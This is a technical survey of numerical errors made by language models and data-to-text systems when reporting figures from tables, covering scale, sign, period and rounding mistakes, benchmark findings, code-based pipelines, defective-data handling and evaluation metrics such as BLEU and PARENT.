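"Revenue in the North was €1,320 in 2025" is too low by a factor of 1,000. If a model misreads every figure this way, its report will still look consistent, because the regions will add up to the stated total and the North will still have grown by 10 percent. Readers can detect the error only from the caption or from some idea of the company's size. If the model gets the scale of only one figure wrong, the regions no longer add up to the total. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) plants wrong magnitudes and other errors in the accounts of 43 large American companies and tests whether models notice the inconsistency. This kind of test can't detect a scale error that affects every figure equally.

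Percentages cause a different problem. The North's share of total revenue was 1,200 / 5,160 = 23.3 percent in 2024 and 1,320 / 5,332 = 24.8 percent in 2025. There are two correct ways to describe the change:

- Difference: 24.8 − 23.3 = 1.5 percentage points
- Relative change: (1,320 / 5,332) / (1,200 / 5,160) − 1 = 6.5 percent

"The North's share rose by 1.5 percent" is wrong because it implies an increase from 23.3 to only 23.6 percent. The model gave the correct number but should have written "percentage points" instead of "percent."

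The third case is a sign error. Revenue in the South fell by 57, or 6.0 percent, but a model might describe this as a rise. The size of the reported rise helps identify the cause. Dropping the minus sign gives a rise of 6.0 percent, while swapping the two years gives 57 / 893, or 6.4 percent.

These cases involve three kinds of error. In a reading error, the model takes the wrong unit, sign or period from the table, such as by overlooking "in thousands" or swapping two years. In a conversion error, it reads the figure correctly but converts it wrongly to another unit or period. In a wording error, it has the right number but describes it wrongly, as with the 1.5 percent. The output doesn't always show which kind occurred. A model that writes "€1,320" may have missed the caption, or it may have read the scale correctly and left out the word "thousand".

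### Billions of yen and half a gigabyte

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, found a conversion error specific to Japanese. Models often wrote "760 million yen" when the correct answer was 7.6 billion. Japanese has a word for 100 million, *oku*, but no single word for a billion, so 7.6 billion yen is 76 oku. Converting between the two systems requires moving the decimal point, which probably explains why the answers were off by a factor of ten.

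Itai and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but their scores for the group of questions that includes unit problems give a rough upper limit. GPT-5 answered 87 percent of these questions correctly in Japanese and 90 percent in English, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 37 and 50 percent. The questions also test other skills, such as deciding whether a 35-year-old falls within an age range, so unit errors account for only some of the wrong answers.

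In an example from outside finance in the same test, models asked for a data capacity in gigabytes answered "500 MB", as in the source document, when the expected answer was "0.5 GB". The two values are equal, so the answer is faithful to the source, but the models ignored the unit in the question. Itai and colleagues suggest telling models explicitly to match the requested unit.

### The right figure for the wrong period

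Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, describe a model that had to track a company's revenue by region. It found the correct values, 70 and 65 percent, but swapped the years, assigning 65 percent to 2022 and 70 percent to 2023. This turned a fall of five percentage points into a rise of five.

Some figures must be converted to match the period being described. Many companies publish running totals for the year, so the second quarterly report covers six months. If the North had revenue of 310 in the first quarter and 650 in the first half, its revenue in the second quarter was 650 − 310 = 340. A model that reports 650 for the second quarter has copied the half-year figure. Accounts also mix flows, such as revenue over a year, with stocks, such as the goods in a warehouse on 31 December. A ratio of the two, such as how many times a year a company sells its inventory, usually needs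 the average stock over the period.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, tested models on full financial statements of up to about 32,000 tokens. Some questions required one value, and others required a table of several measures over several periods. When producing a whole table, models sometimes took figures from the column next to the correct one, even though they could do the same calculation in isolation. Without the formulas in the prompt, they also confused stocks with flows and mishandled running totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 70.7 percent of the tables correctly with the formulas and 38.2 percent without them, so much of its difficulty was in knowing which figures to combine.

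### Shares of each error

Fin-RATE has four categories for errors with numbers. The examples here are from the sales table.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Faulty rounding; confusing percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) | Total growth of 3.4 percent, when it was 3.3 |
| Units and scales | Millions for billions, the wrong currency, a ratio for an amount | €1,320 for the North |
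| Time mismatch | The wrong year or quarter | €610,000 for the West in 2025 |
| Computation | The right data with the wrong formula or arithmetic | Total growth of 4.0 percent, from averaging the regional rates |

Sign errors have no category of their own, so a fall reported as a rise might count as a computation error or an invented trend.

Jiang and colleagues gave 17 models 7,500 questions about company filings, along with the passages needed to answer them. On questions about one company over several years, time mismatches made up 5.0 percent of the errors, and misunderstanding the question made up 35.4 percent. The share of time mismatches was lower on the other two types of question.

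The 5 percent figure probably underestimates how often a wrong period was involved. The language models that judged the answers had to choose one main error for each, with up to two secondary ones, and a swapped year can also look like an invented trend. The judges also compared each answer with a reference answer rather than the filing, so they could miss a wrong period or unit in any figure that the reference answer didn't include.

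On questions that required several documents, models trained for finance made fewer precision, unit and computation errors than general open models, but this doesn't mean that they read units better. When comparing companies, the finance models answered only 1.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 6.7 percent for the general models. Empty answers can't contain unit errors, and about 37 percent of the finance models' answers were empty or irrelevant, compared with 24 percent for the general models.

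A category's share of errors can also rise when a system improves. *FinSAgent* (2026) applies the same categories to a system that divides questions about filings among several specialised agents. On one test set, precision errors made up 15 percent of its mistakes, or about four of roughly 26, while the systems it was compared with had none. The paper attributes this to the system having solved earlier problems, such as finding and understanding the right passage. An answer based on the wrong passage is labelled as a passage error, even if its rounding is also wrong.

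The name of an error category can also be misleading. The FinReason Cup, a 2026 competition in checking company filings, published an official "calculation-error rate". *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) concludes that this rate does not measure arithmetic failures, and that the difference is clearest for the winning entries. In general, a result can be wrong because an input has the wrong sign or scale, even if the arithmetic is correct.

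### The missing minus sign

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave three models short calculation problems about changes, profit margins, averages and similar figures. The models had to reply with only a number, which the researchers compared with the output of a Python program.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Python | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 49 of 50 |
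| Ministral 3 8B | 72 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 of 100 |

All of Ministral's wrong answers to questions about a change dropped the minus sign, giving 11.30 instead of −11.30, for example. This may be a wording error, since "revenue fell by 11.30" needs no minus sign when the verb gives the direction. A reply of "11.30" alone doesn't show whether the model would have written "fell" or "rose". A written report could also contain the opposite mistake, "fell by −11.30", which literally describes a rise.

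Mistral 7B, an older model, made more serious errors. When revenue fell from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, it reported a rise of 6.83 percent instead of a fall of 9.44 percent. Dropping the minus sign would have given a rise of 9.44 percent, and swapping the periods would have given 10.42 percent, so neither mistake alone explains the answer. Mistral got 58 percent of the simple differences right, but none of the percentage changes between quarters or years.

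GPT-5's only mistake was in averaging three quarters, where it gave 24.71 instead of 24.05. A score of 98 percent on 50 problems is compatible with a true error rate of several percent, but the advantage over the small models is far too large to be chance. The problems were also simpler than many real questions. In *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions from real users of a financial platform, GPT-5 scored 89.2 percent on calculations and Gemini 3 scored 85.8 percent. They scored only 68.3 and 69.7 percent at judging whether given financial data were accurate. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, but the results are a reason to be cautious about asking a model to check the figures in a report.

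Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. Most of the tests use company accounts, so their error rates may not carry over to clinical or scientific tables, where one column might be in milligrams and the next in micrograms.

### Rounding and tolerance

Reports usually round figures, and a scoring rule has to distinguish rounding from error. One reasonable rule is to accept a figure if the correct value rounds to it at the precision shown. For a number with d decimal places, this means

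|stated value − correct value| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

Reporting total revenue of €5,332,000 as "€5.3 million" is acceptable, because the figure is rounded correctly. If a model misread the South's 893 as 898, it would report a total of €5,337,000. That is closer to the true total than €5.3 million, but it is a misstatement, because it is given to the nearest thousand and is off by €5,000.

Correctly rounded totals can still mislead readers about growth. In "Revenue rose from €5.2 million to €5.3 million", both totals are rounded correctly, but a reader who calculates growth from them will get 1.9 percent, when the actual growth was 3.3 percent.

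Many tests instead accept any answer within a fixed distance of the correct one. Rajpurohit and colleagues accepted answers within 0.1 or 1 percent of the correct value. For the sales table, the 1 percent rule would accept any total from €5,279,000 to €5,385,000, including the misread €5,337,000. A 3 percent limit would have accepted GPT-5's wrong average and given the model a perfect score.

An absolute error limit of 0.1 is strict for a percentage written as −9.44 but very loose if the test stores percentages as fractions. The test would then accept either of the North's two correct figures, 0.015 and 0.065, in place of the other. It would also miss a sign error, accepting −0.02 for the East's growth of 0.02.

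Strict scoring creates its own errors, such as rejecting "500 MB". It can also reject answers because of rounding in the middle of a calculation. The North's share grew by 6.5 percent if we use exact values, but by 6.4 percent if we use the rounded shares of 23.3 and 24.8. A test that requires an exact match to one decimal place would reject 6.4, although most readers wouldn't care about the difference.

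Tong and colleagues specified the unit and the number of decimal places in their questions, which removes much of this ambiguity. But they counted a table as correct only if every required value was right, which makes a model look much worse than a count of wrong values would. The tables averaged 7.75 values. If errors were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 70.7 percent would mean that about 96 percent of its individual values were right, and its score of 38.2 percent without formulas would mean that about 88 percent were.

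The same scoring rule can also miss errors. Its formula checks whether each required number appears somewhere in the model's table, but not whether it is in the right cell, so a table with the figures for two years swapped would pass.

### Keeping the unit with the number

Many companies also have to file their accounts in XBRL, a format in which each figure carries machine-readable labels for what it measures, its unit and its period. This should make reading errors less likely, because a model doesn't have to find these details in a caption or heading. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* reports on an academic study of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The error rate was 9.2 percent when the AI worked from XBRL data, 15.8 percent with HTML and 18.2 percent with plain text. These rates cover all errors, so they don't show how much of the improvement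 came from units and periods.

The labels can be wrong too, since companies make the same kinds of mistake as language models. Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, a law firm's guide to annual reports, lists wrong units, scales, types of period and signs, such as a loss labelled as a gain. According to XBRL International's *SEC staff flag dating woes*, the American securities regulator has found companies reusing dates from an earlier filing, or entering the end of the calendar year when their financial year ends on a different date. Programs can easily catch some of these mistakes. XBRL US, the American branch of the organisation behind the format, publishes rules that flag suspicious entries such as a negative cost.

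## Computing with code, and the errors that remain

The main remedy for wrong aggregates is to calculate them with code. A language model writes a query or program, a computer runs it on the data, and the result goes into a sentence. Because the code processes every row it selects, it avoids the errors that build up when a model counts row by row, however long the table is. But the model can still write code that calculates the wrong thing.

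### The sales table in FACTS

*FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2026) describes a system that uses database queries and a sentence template to answer questions about tables. The model that writes the queries and template receives only the question and the names and data types of the columns. For the sales table, it would receive the column name "Region" with the type text, and "2024" and "2025" with the type number, but not the figure 893 or the name "South".

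Suppose a user asks, "How did total revenue change from 2024 to 2025, and which regions declined?" FACTS would work in three steps.

1. The model breaks the question into narrower ones, such as "What is the sum of each year's column?" and "In which rows is 2025 lower than 2024?" It can also add rules for leaving out rows.
2. It writes queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and a computer runs them on the table.
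3. It writes a template with gaps for the results.

The queries and template might look like this, in simplified form:

```
SELECT SUM("2024") AS old, SUM("2025") AS new,
       100.0 * (SUM("2025") - SUM("2024")) / SUM("2024") AS change
FROM sales;

SELECT "Region" FROM sales WHERE "2025" < "2024";

Revenue {rose/fell} by {change} percent, from {old} to {new}.
It declined in: {regions}.
```

The first query returns 5,160, 5,332 and 3.33, and the second returns "South". The finished text is "Revenue rose by 3.3 percent, from 5,160 to 5,332. It declined in: South." At each step, three language models vote on whether to accept the work, and the first model revises whatever they reject.

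The numbers are right, but the unit is missing because the column names don't include "thousands of euros". Users can prevent this by stating the unit in the question.

A template works for any table with the same columns and needs no further calls to a model. The company could use this one for each of its subsidiaries, but not for next year's table, whose columns will be "2025" and "2026". If the company stored its data in columns called "Region", "Year" and "Revenue", it would have to change only the years in the query and text.

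Fixed wording can also become false when the data change. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the query selects the three largest savings balances, and the template always begins "The three accounts with the highest savings balances are". If the table had only two accounts, the text would still refer to three. If two accounts tied for third place, the query would keep only the one that comes first alphabetically, and the text would not mention the other.

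Yuan and colleagues present FACTS as a way to keep confidential data away from outside models. The protection is incomplete because the voting models also judge the finished summary, which contains calculated values.

### How often FACTS is right

Yuan and colleagues checked 200 results by hand. The query matched the question in 97 percent of cases and returned the right values in 94 percent, and the template expressed the query's results correctly in 98 percent. They estimate that about 92 percent of summaries (0.94 × 0.98) are free of factual errors.

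Reusing a template multiplies these errors, since a wrong template produces a wrong summary for every table. It also makes checking easier, because a person can check one template instead of a hundred summaries. The three voting models can't replace that check, since about 6 percent of the queries they approved gave wrong results. The paper reports 3 percent because it averages this rate with that of an earlier step, in which the voters made no mistakes.

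In a side-by-side comparison, evaluators preferred FACTS to SPaGe, a system that plans its calculations as a graph, for correctness in 59 percent of cases. They preferred SPaGe in at most 41 percent, since they could also choose neither. Yuan and colleagues did not count SPaGe's errors, so it is unclear how many errors FACTS avoids.

### Rules and hybrids in the GEM 2024 task

Several systems in the GEM 2024 competition combined rules with language models. Half of the inputs used types of fact from an established test set, and half used types from a new collection. The table gives Sedoc and colleagues' average human ratings for English, on a scale of 1 to 7.

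| System | Method | No omissions: established | New | No additions: established | New | Fluency: established | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.72 | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.00 | 4.81 | 4.39 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules write a draft, a small model rephrases it | 4.59 | 4.34 | 4.50 | 4.12 | 5.25 | 4.89 |
| SaarLST | A program finds similar examples, a language model writes | 5.75 | 6.03 | 5.50 | 5.81 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
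| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | A small model orders the facts, GPT-4 writes | 5.33 | – | 5.62 | – | 6.12 | – |

*pyrealb at the GEM’24 Data-to-text Task* (Lapalme, 2024) reports that RDFpyrealb, a Python program, runs quickly on an ordinary laptop. On the established types of fact, it matched SaarLST on omissions but was the least fluent system in the competition. On the new types, its content scores fell, while SaarLST's rose. Its grammar score fell too, so clumsy wording may again have lowered its content scores.

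Rules also take work to extend. Mille, Sabry and Belz (2024), in *DCU-NLG-Small at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, needed new sentence templates for 57 of the 74 new types of fact. Writing them took about two hours, or two minutes each. That is manageable for a company that reports the same measures every month but impractical for a system that has to describe any table. Language models can take over some of this work. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes a rule-based system that was built with a model's help and ran on a single processor.

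Mille and colleagues' hybrid scored worst on average for both omissions and additions. They had expected it to omit and add less than a model that works directly from the data, because the rule-based draft already contained every fact. The raters did not score the drafts, so we can't be sure where the content was lost, but the rephrasing model is the likely cause.

DCU-ADAPT-modPB lost content at an earlier stage. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, found that the small model sometimes dropped facts while ordering them, so those facts were missing from GPT-4's input. This fits the system's scores, which were the highest for additions and fluency but only middling for omissions.

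SaarLST had the best overall average ratings. Its program finds worked examples with the same types of fact as the input and adds them to the prompt. Jobanputra and Demberg, in *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*, credit this retrieval step for the result, but SaarLST also used one of the largest models in the competition, and we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributed.

The designs differ in what they guarantee:

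| Design | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | The same data always produce the same text | Fluency, and any type of fact without a rule |
| Query and template | Every calculated number comes from a query that anyone can rerun | Other questions and other columns |
| Rules, then rephrasing | A complete draft, but nothing about the final text | Control over the final wording |
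| Language model with a plan or examples | Nothing | A way to trace each value |
| Code agent | The computer carries out the program exactly | A fixed program that someone can check once |

A code agent is the most flexible of these because it writes a new program for every question. It also writes its own final answer, so it can still miscopy a correct result.

### Correct programs that answer the wrong question

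Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, tested code agents on 178 government datasets, with an average of about 210,000 rows. Their agent received a summary of each column, wrote a Python program, and could revise it up to three times if it failed to run. A further check looked for implausible output, such as an empty chart. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent answered 50.2 percent of individual questions correctly, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it answered 53.4 percent. Hasegawa and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers from the Gemini agent:

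| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed implicit condition | 32.4% | Adding up the rows for "male", "female" and "total" |
| Data transformation | 23.2% | Reading 3/4/2025 as March 4 when it means 3 April |
| Earlier mistake carried over | 8.7% | Building on a wrong answer to the previous question |
| Chart error | 6.8% | A time axis that doesn't match the period in the question |
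| Wrong table | 4.3% | Using the table for a different year |
| Misunderstood documentation | 3.9% | Misapplying the definitions in a data dictionary |

Most of these mistakes produce no error message. The program runs and returns a plausible number that answers a slightly different question. For example, a program written to find the total population may count people twice because the person asking didn't think to rule that out.

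This can happen with the sales table, where the North and the West both grew by 10 percent. The query "sort the regions by growth and return the first" seems to be a fair translation of "Which region grew fastest?", but it returns only one of the two, without showing the tie. No region grew faster than the one returned, but the user will conclude that it grew faster than all the others.

Transformation errors can be more serious. Suppose the file stores the 2025 figures as text, with commas. A common way to convert text to numbers leaves a blank for any entry it can't parse, so "1,320" and "2,448" disappear and the total becomes 893 + 671 = 1,564 instead of 5,332. If the program skips the conversion and looks for the largest entry, it picks the South's 893, because 8 comes after 1, 2 and 6 in alphabetical order.

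A model needs information about what the columns contain to avoid such mistakes. Hasegawa and colleagues compared several ways of giving this information to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It answered 31.0 percent of question sets correctly when given the first ten rows, 27.5 percent when given the column details and up to 200 rows, and 36.0 percent when given a summary suited to each column's type, such as a list of all categories. Such a list would show that "total" is one of the entries. FACTS keeps the data private by giving its model no entries, which makes missed conditions more likely because the model can't account for a row of totals unless the user mentions it.

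### Tables with defects

Government tables are published with some care, but many working tables contain mistakes. For *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), data experts collected 53 questions about real tables and cleaned the tables. They then wrote programs that damaged up to 10 percent of the rows in one of five ways. To get the correct answer, a model must repair the damaged rows, or remove them where repair is impossible.

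To illustrate the defects, suppose the sales table has a fourth column with the change since 2024. The South's row would then be 950, 893, −57. The percentages show how often three code agents answered correctly on tables of about 8,000 tokens.

| Defect | The South's row | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950, 893, −57 | 100% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Missing value | 950, blank, −57 | 50.9% | 73.6% | 37.7% |
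| Bad value | 950, 9999, −57 | 54.7% | 54.7% | 41.5% |
| Outlier | 950, 89,300, −57 | 83.3% | 64.6% | 60.4% |
| Inconsistent format | 950, "893k", −57 | 79.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Inconsistent logic | 950, 983, −57 | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.4% |

The agents made errors even though the prompt warned them about all five kinds of defect. Contradictions between columns were the hardest for all three agents, probably because each value looks normal on its own. With code, o4-mini made no mistakes on clean tables, so its errors on damaged ones came from the defects, not the arithmetic. The models are from 2025, and newer ones should do better.

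Gu and colleagues found that agents sometimes applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a blank, without working out what was wrong. This helps when the rows should be deleted, and o4-mini got 67.6 percent of answers right in those cases. It got only 44.8 percent right when it had to work out the correct value from other cells.

The choice can change a report's main message. If the South's 2025 figure is blank, a program could handle it in at least three ways:

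| Treatment | 2024 total | 2025 total | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the blank when adding up | 5,160 | 4,439 | −14.0% |
| Drop the South's row | 4,210 | 4,439 | +5.4% |
| Calculate 950 − 57 = 893 | 5,160 | 5,332 | +3.3% |

SQL applies the first treatment by default. This compares four regions in 2024 with three in 2025 and makes growth look like a steep fall.

### Row order and the search for bad data

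An agent has to find the defects in a table before it can handle them. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding them depends on where the bad rows are. They reordered the rows in 60 damaged tables from RADAR without changing the rows' contents. The questions did not refer to row positions, so the right answers stayed the same. A model succeeded only if it listed every row with an error that could affect the answer.

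These are the success rates when the models read the table without running code:

| Model | Bad rows at the top | Bad rows at the bottom | Bad rows together | Bad rows spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 72.3% | 56.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 46.3% |

All three models found more of the bad rows when those rows were at the bottom or close together. Only the order of the rows changed, so it must have caused the difference. A program that searches for blanks finds them wherever they are, and when the models could also inspect the table with code, the effects were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

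Shuffling can therefore help. When Qwen Plus read five differently shuffled copies of each table, it found all the relevant rows in 78.7 percent of cases, compared with 58.9 percent for five readings in the original order. But on 13 tables with no error relevant to the question, it wrongly flagged at least one row in ten.

### Why marking the errors is not enough

If finding defects were the main difficulty, pointing them out should solve most of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 154 tables in three versions. The original version contained the defects. The marked version put a label around every relevant bad value and told the model that these values were wrong. In the repaired version, human reviewers had corrected the values or removed the rows. These are the shares of right answers from code agents:

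| Model | Original | Marked | Repaired | Gain from marked to repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% | 41.6 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% | 59.1 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% | 39.0 points |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, which could be due to chance. Repairing them raised it by a further 39 to 59 points.

A label marking the South's 983 as wrong doesn't give the correct value. The agent has to work out that the 2024 figure plus the change should equal the 2025 figure, check this against the other rows, and calculate 893. If the table had no column for the change, the agent would have to determine that the value can't be recovered and leave out the row. It also has to make the correction before filtering or adding up the data. A mistake in any of these steps leads to a wrong answer.

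The test's design partly explains the size of the gap. The labels put text into columns of numbers, which the program must also handle. The reviewers also checked that their repairs led to the expected answer, so the repaired tables required little beyond calculation. But a separate experiment without labels supports the same conclusion. After reading the shuffled copies, Qwen Plus had found every relevant bad row in 111 tables. It still gave wrong answers for 39 of them, even with detailed instructions on when to correct a value, drop a row or leave the data alone. With only general instructions, it gave 54 wrong answers.

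Zhang and colleagues combined the shuffled readings with the detailed instructions and tested the combination on all 313 tables in a standard RADAR subset. Accuracy rose for all five models, by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 67.7 percent, far below the scores on repaired tables.

### Reporting excluded and corrected rows

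Each of RADAR's questions has one accepted repair, but in practice analysts can reasonably disagree about how to treat a bad value. Readers can't judge the choice unless the report mentions it. For example, "Revenue rose by 5.4 percent" follows from the table once the South's row is removed, but it is false for the company as a whole. "Revenue rose by 5.4 percent in the three regions with complete data; the 2025 figure for the South is missing" is faithful to the original table.

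A report should give the number of excluded rows, the reason for excluding them and, where possible, their share of the total. The South had 18 percent of revenue in 2024, so leaving it out matters more than "one row excluded" suggests. For a corrected value, the report should give the original entry, the replacement and the basis for it, such as "calculated from the 2024 figure and the reported change". If another reasonable way of handling the data would reverse the conclusion, the report should give that result too.

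A program can collect much of this information while it calculates. In SQL, `COUNT(*)` counts all rows and `COUNT("2025")` counts only those with a 2025 figure. If the South's figure were blank, the two counts would be 4 and 3. A template could print a warning whenever the counts differ.

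## Automatic metrics that compare a text with its table

A researcher who tests ten systems on a thousand tables has 10,000 texts to check, far too many to read. Automatic metrics can score them all quickly. The generated test programs in STAT-TO-TEXT are one such metric, but most metrics don't run code.

| Metric | Compares the text with | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | A reference text | Shared runs of words |
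| PARENT | A reference text and the table | Shared runs of words, plus words from the table |
| Fact extraction | The table | Whether extracted facts match records |
| Data-QuestEval | The table | Whether both give the same answers to questions |
| Entailment | The table, rewritten as sentences | Whether each follows from the other |

Two sentences about the sales table show how these metrics differ. Both give revenue in thousands of euros, as the table does.

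- Correct: "Revenue in the South was 893 in 2025."
- False: "Revenue in the South was 1,320 in 2025." (This is the North's figure.)

### Overlap with a reference text

BLEU comes from machine translation. It compares a text with a reference, usually a description that a person wrote, and ignores the table.

BLEU = β × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and β is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference.

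If the reference is identical to the correct sentence, that sentence scores 1. The false sentence scores 0.59, because it shares 7 of its 8 words, 5 of 7 two-word runs, 3 of 6 three-word runs and 2 of 5 four-word runs with the reference. If the person writing the reference had instead chosen to write about the North: "Revenue in the North was 1,320 in 2025," the false sentence would score 0.50. The correct one would score 0, because it shares no four-word run with that reference.

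References often contain different facts from the text being scored, and some contain facts that aren't in the table. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) found that 62 percent of the references in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies and their fact boxes, contain information that isn't in the table. One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table doesn't name a band. A text that puts him in the Grateful Dead gets a higher BLEU score (0.79) than one that correctly calls him a drummer from Seattle (0.73).

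BERTScore uses a neural network to measure similarity instead of counting exact word matches, so it gives credit for synonyms, but it still depends on the reference. Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues (2025) note in *TabXEval*, a study of metrics for generated tables, that BERTScore also overlooks structural errors such as swapped columns.

### Overlap with the reference and the table

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT to correct for references that diverge from their tables. To calculate precision, PARENT scores each run of one to four words in the generated text. A run scores 1 if it is in the reference. Otherwise, its score is the share of its words that appear anywhere in the table. PARENT averages the scores for each run length, then takes the geometric mean of the four averages, as BLEU does.

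Recall has two parts:

- Reference recall is the share of the reference's runs that the text repeats. Each run has the weight w(g), so words that aren't in the table count for little.
- Table recall is the average share of each table value that the text mentions.

Recall = (reference recall)^(1−λ) × (table recall)^λ

PARENT = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weight λ determines how much the table matters. By default, 1−λ is the reference's own table recall.

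Word overlap with the table alone can't distinguish the correct sentence from the false one. The table contains "South", "893" and "2025" from the correct sentence and "South", "1,320" and "2025" from the false one, so w is 3/8 for each whole sentence. Every shorter run of words also has the same w in both sentences, because the two numbers are in the same position and both are in the table.

Any difference in precision must therefore come from the reference. If the reference is the correct sentence, five of the false sentence's seven two-word runs count as 1. The other two, "was 1,320" and "1,320 in", count as 0.5 each because 1,320 is in the table. This gives a precision of 6/7, compared with 5/7 under BLEU. The results table combines all four run lengths and covers three possible references.

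| Reference | BLEU, correct | BLEU, false | PARENT precision, correct | PARENT precision, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the South was 893 in 2025 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Revenue in the East was 2,448 in 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Revenue in the North was 1,320 in 2025 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Even with the most helpful reference, the full PARENT scores are close, at 0.28 for the correct sentence and 0.25 for the false one. Both are low because each sentence mentions only one of the table's eight figures, so table recall is 1/8.

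*ToTTo* (2020) uses a variant for tasks in which someone has highlighted the cells to describe, and only these cells count towards table recall. If the South's 2025 figure is the only highlighted cell, the correct sentence has a table recall of 1 and the false one has a table recall of 0. This variant can distinguish the sentences, provided λ gives table recall some weight.

### Extracting facts from the text

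Fact extraction keeps a number together with the thing it describes. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, introduced it along with RotoWire, a collection of basketball reports and statistics. For every name and number in the same sentence, a neural network predicts how they are related, such as "points scored", or that they are unrelated. The main score is

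precision = extracted facts that are in the table / all extracted facts

Two further scores compare the choice and order of facts with those in the reference.

A good extractor would get the fact "South, 2025 revenue, 1,320" from the false sentence. The table has no such record, so precision is 0, compared with 1 for the correct sentence. But if the extractor labelled "South" and "1,320" as unrelated, the metric would not count the error. Wiseman and colleagues' extractor was over 90 percent accurate, but it found only about 60 percent of the relations in the data.

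For a sample of sentences, people counted the facts that the table supported and the facts that it contradicted. From these counts we can calculate the share of facts that were supported and compare it with the extractor's precision. The neural models differ in how they copy values and in how they were trained.

| Source of the text | Precision by extraction | Supported share by human count | BLEU, out of 100 |
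|---|---|---|---|
| Template program | 99% | – | 6.9 |
| Human writers | 92% | 74% | – |
| Conditional copy | 69% | 67% | 13.3 |
| Joint copy, two training additions | 61% | 68% | 12.8 |
| Joint copy, one training addition | 58% | 56% | 10.0 |
| Joint copy | 48% | 42% | 10.4 |

Extraction and the human counts give similar results for the neural models. BLEU ranks the template program last, although almost every fact extracted from its texts was in the table. These models are obsolete, but the example still shows why a low BLEU score is poor evidence of false statements.

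The main drawback of extraction is that each kind of table needs its own extractor. The one Dhingra and colleagues trained for WikiBio, which covers far more types of fact than basketball tables do, had an F1 score of only 35.1 percent. Extraction also can't verify a total or a comparison unless a program first adds it to the records.

### Asking the same questions of table and text

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) compares a table and a text by asking questions about each. One neural network writes questions about the table, and another answers them using only the text, which can reveal omissions. The networks then write questions about the text and answer them from the table, which can reveal false or added statements. The score is the average similarity between the expected answers and the answers given.

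Rebuffel and colleagues trained these networks without hand-written questions about tables. They used an existing generator of questions about text to produce questions from the descriptions in a data-to-text training set, then paired each question with the table that the description was based on.

For the false sentence, a useful question would be "What was the South's revenue in 2025?" The answer is 1,320 according to the text and 893 according to the table, so the metric can detect the error and show where it is. This depends on the answering network finding the right cell, and that network, like the model under test, can confuse rows and columns. Rebuffel and colleagues also use BERTScore to compare answers so that "French" can match "France", but this may also give partial credit when two numbers differ.

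### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner apply their definitions of omission and hallucination with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. A template turns each fact into a sentence. The model checks for omissions by testing whether each fact follows from the generated text, and for hallucinations by testing whether the text follows from all the facts together. A text passes a test if entailment is more probable than either contradiction or a neutral result.

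In one example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives a probability of 0.97 that the text implies the location, but only 0.04 that it implies Blue Spice is a pub, so the metric reports an omission. It also reports a hallucination, because the model gives a probability of only 0.11 that the data imply the text.

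For the sales table, the template could be "Revenue in the [region] in [year] was [figure]." The fact "Revenue in the South in 2025 was 893" entails the correct sentence and contradicts the false one, so this metric should also distinguish the two. A sentence about total revenue is harder to check, because the entailment model would have to add four figures.

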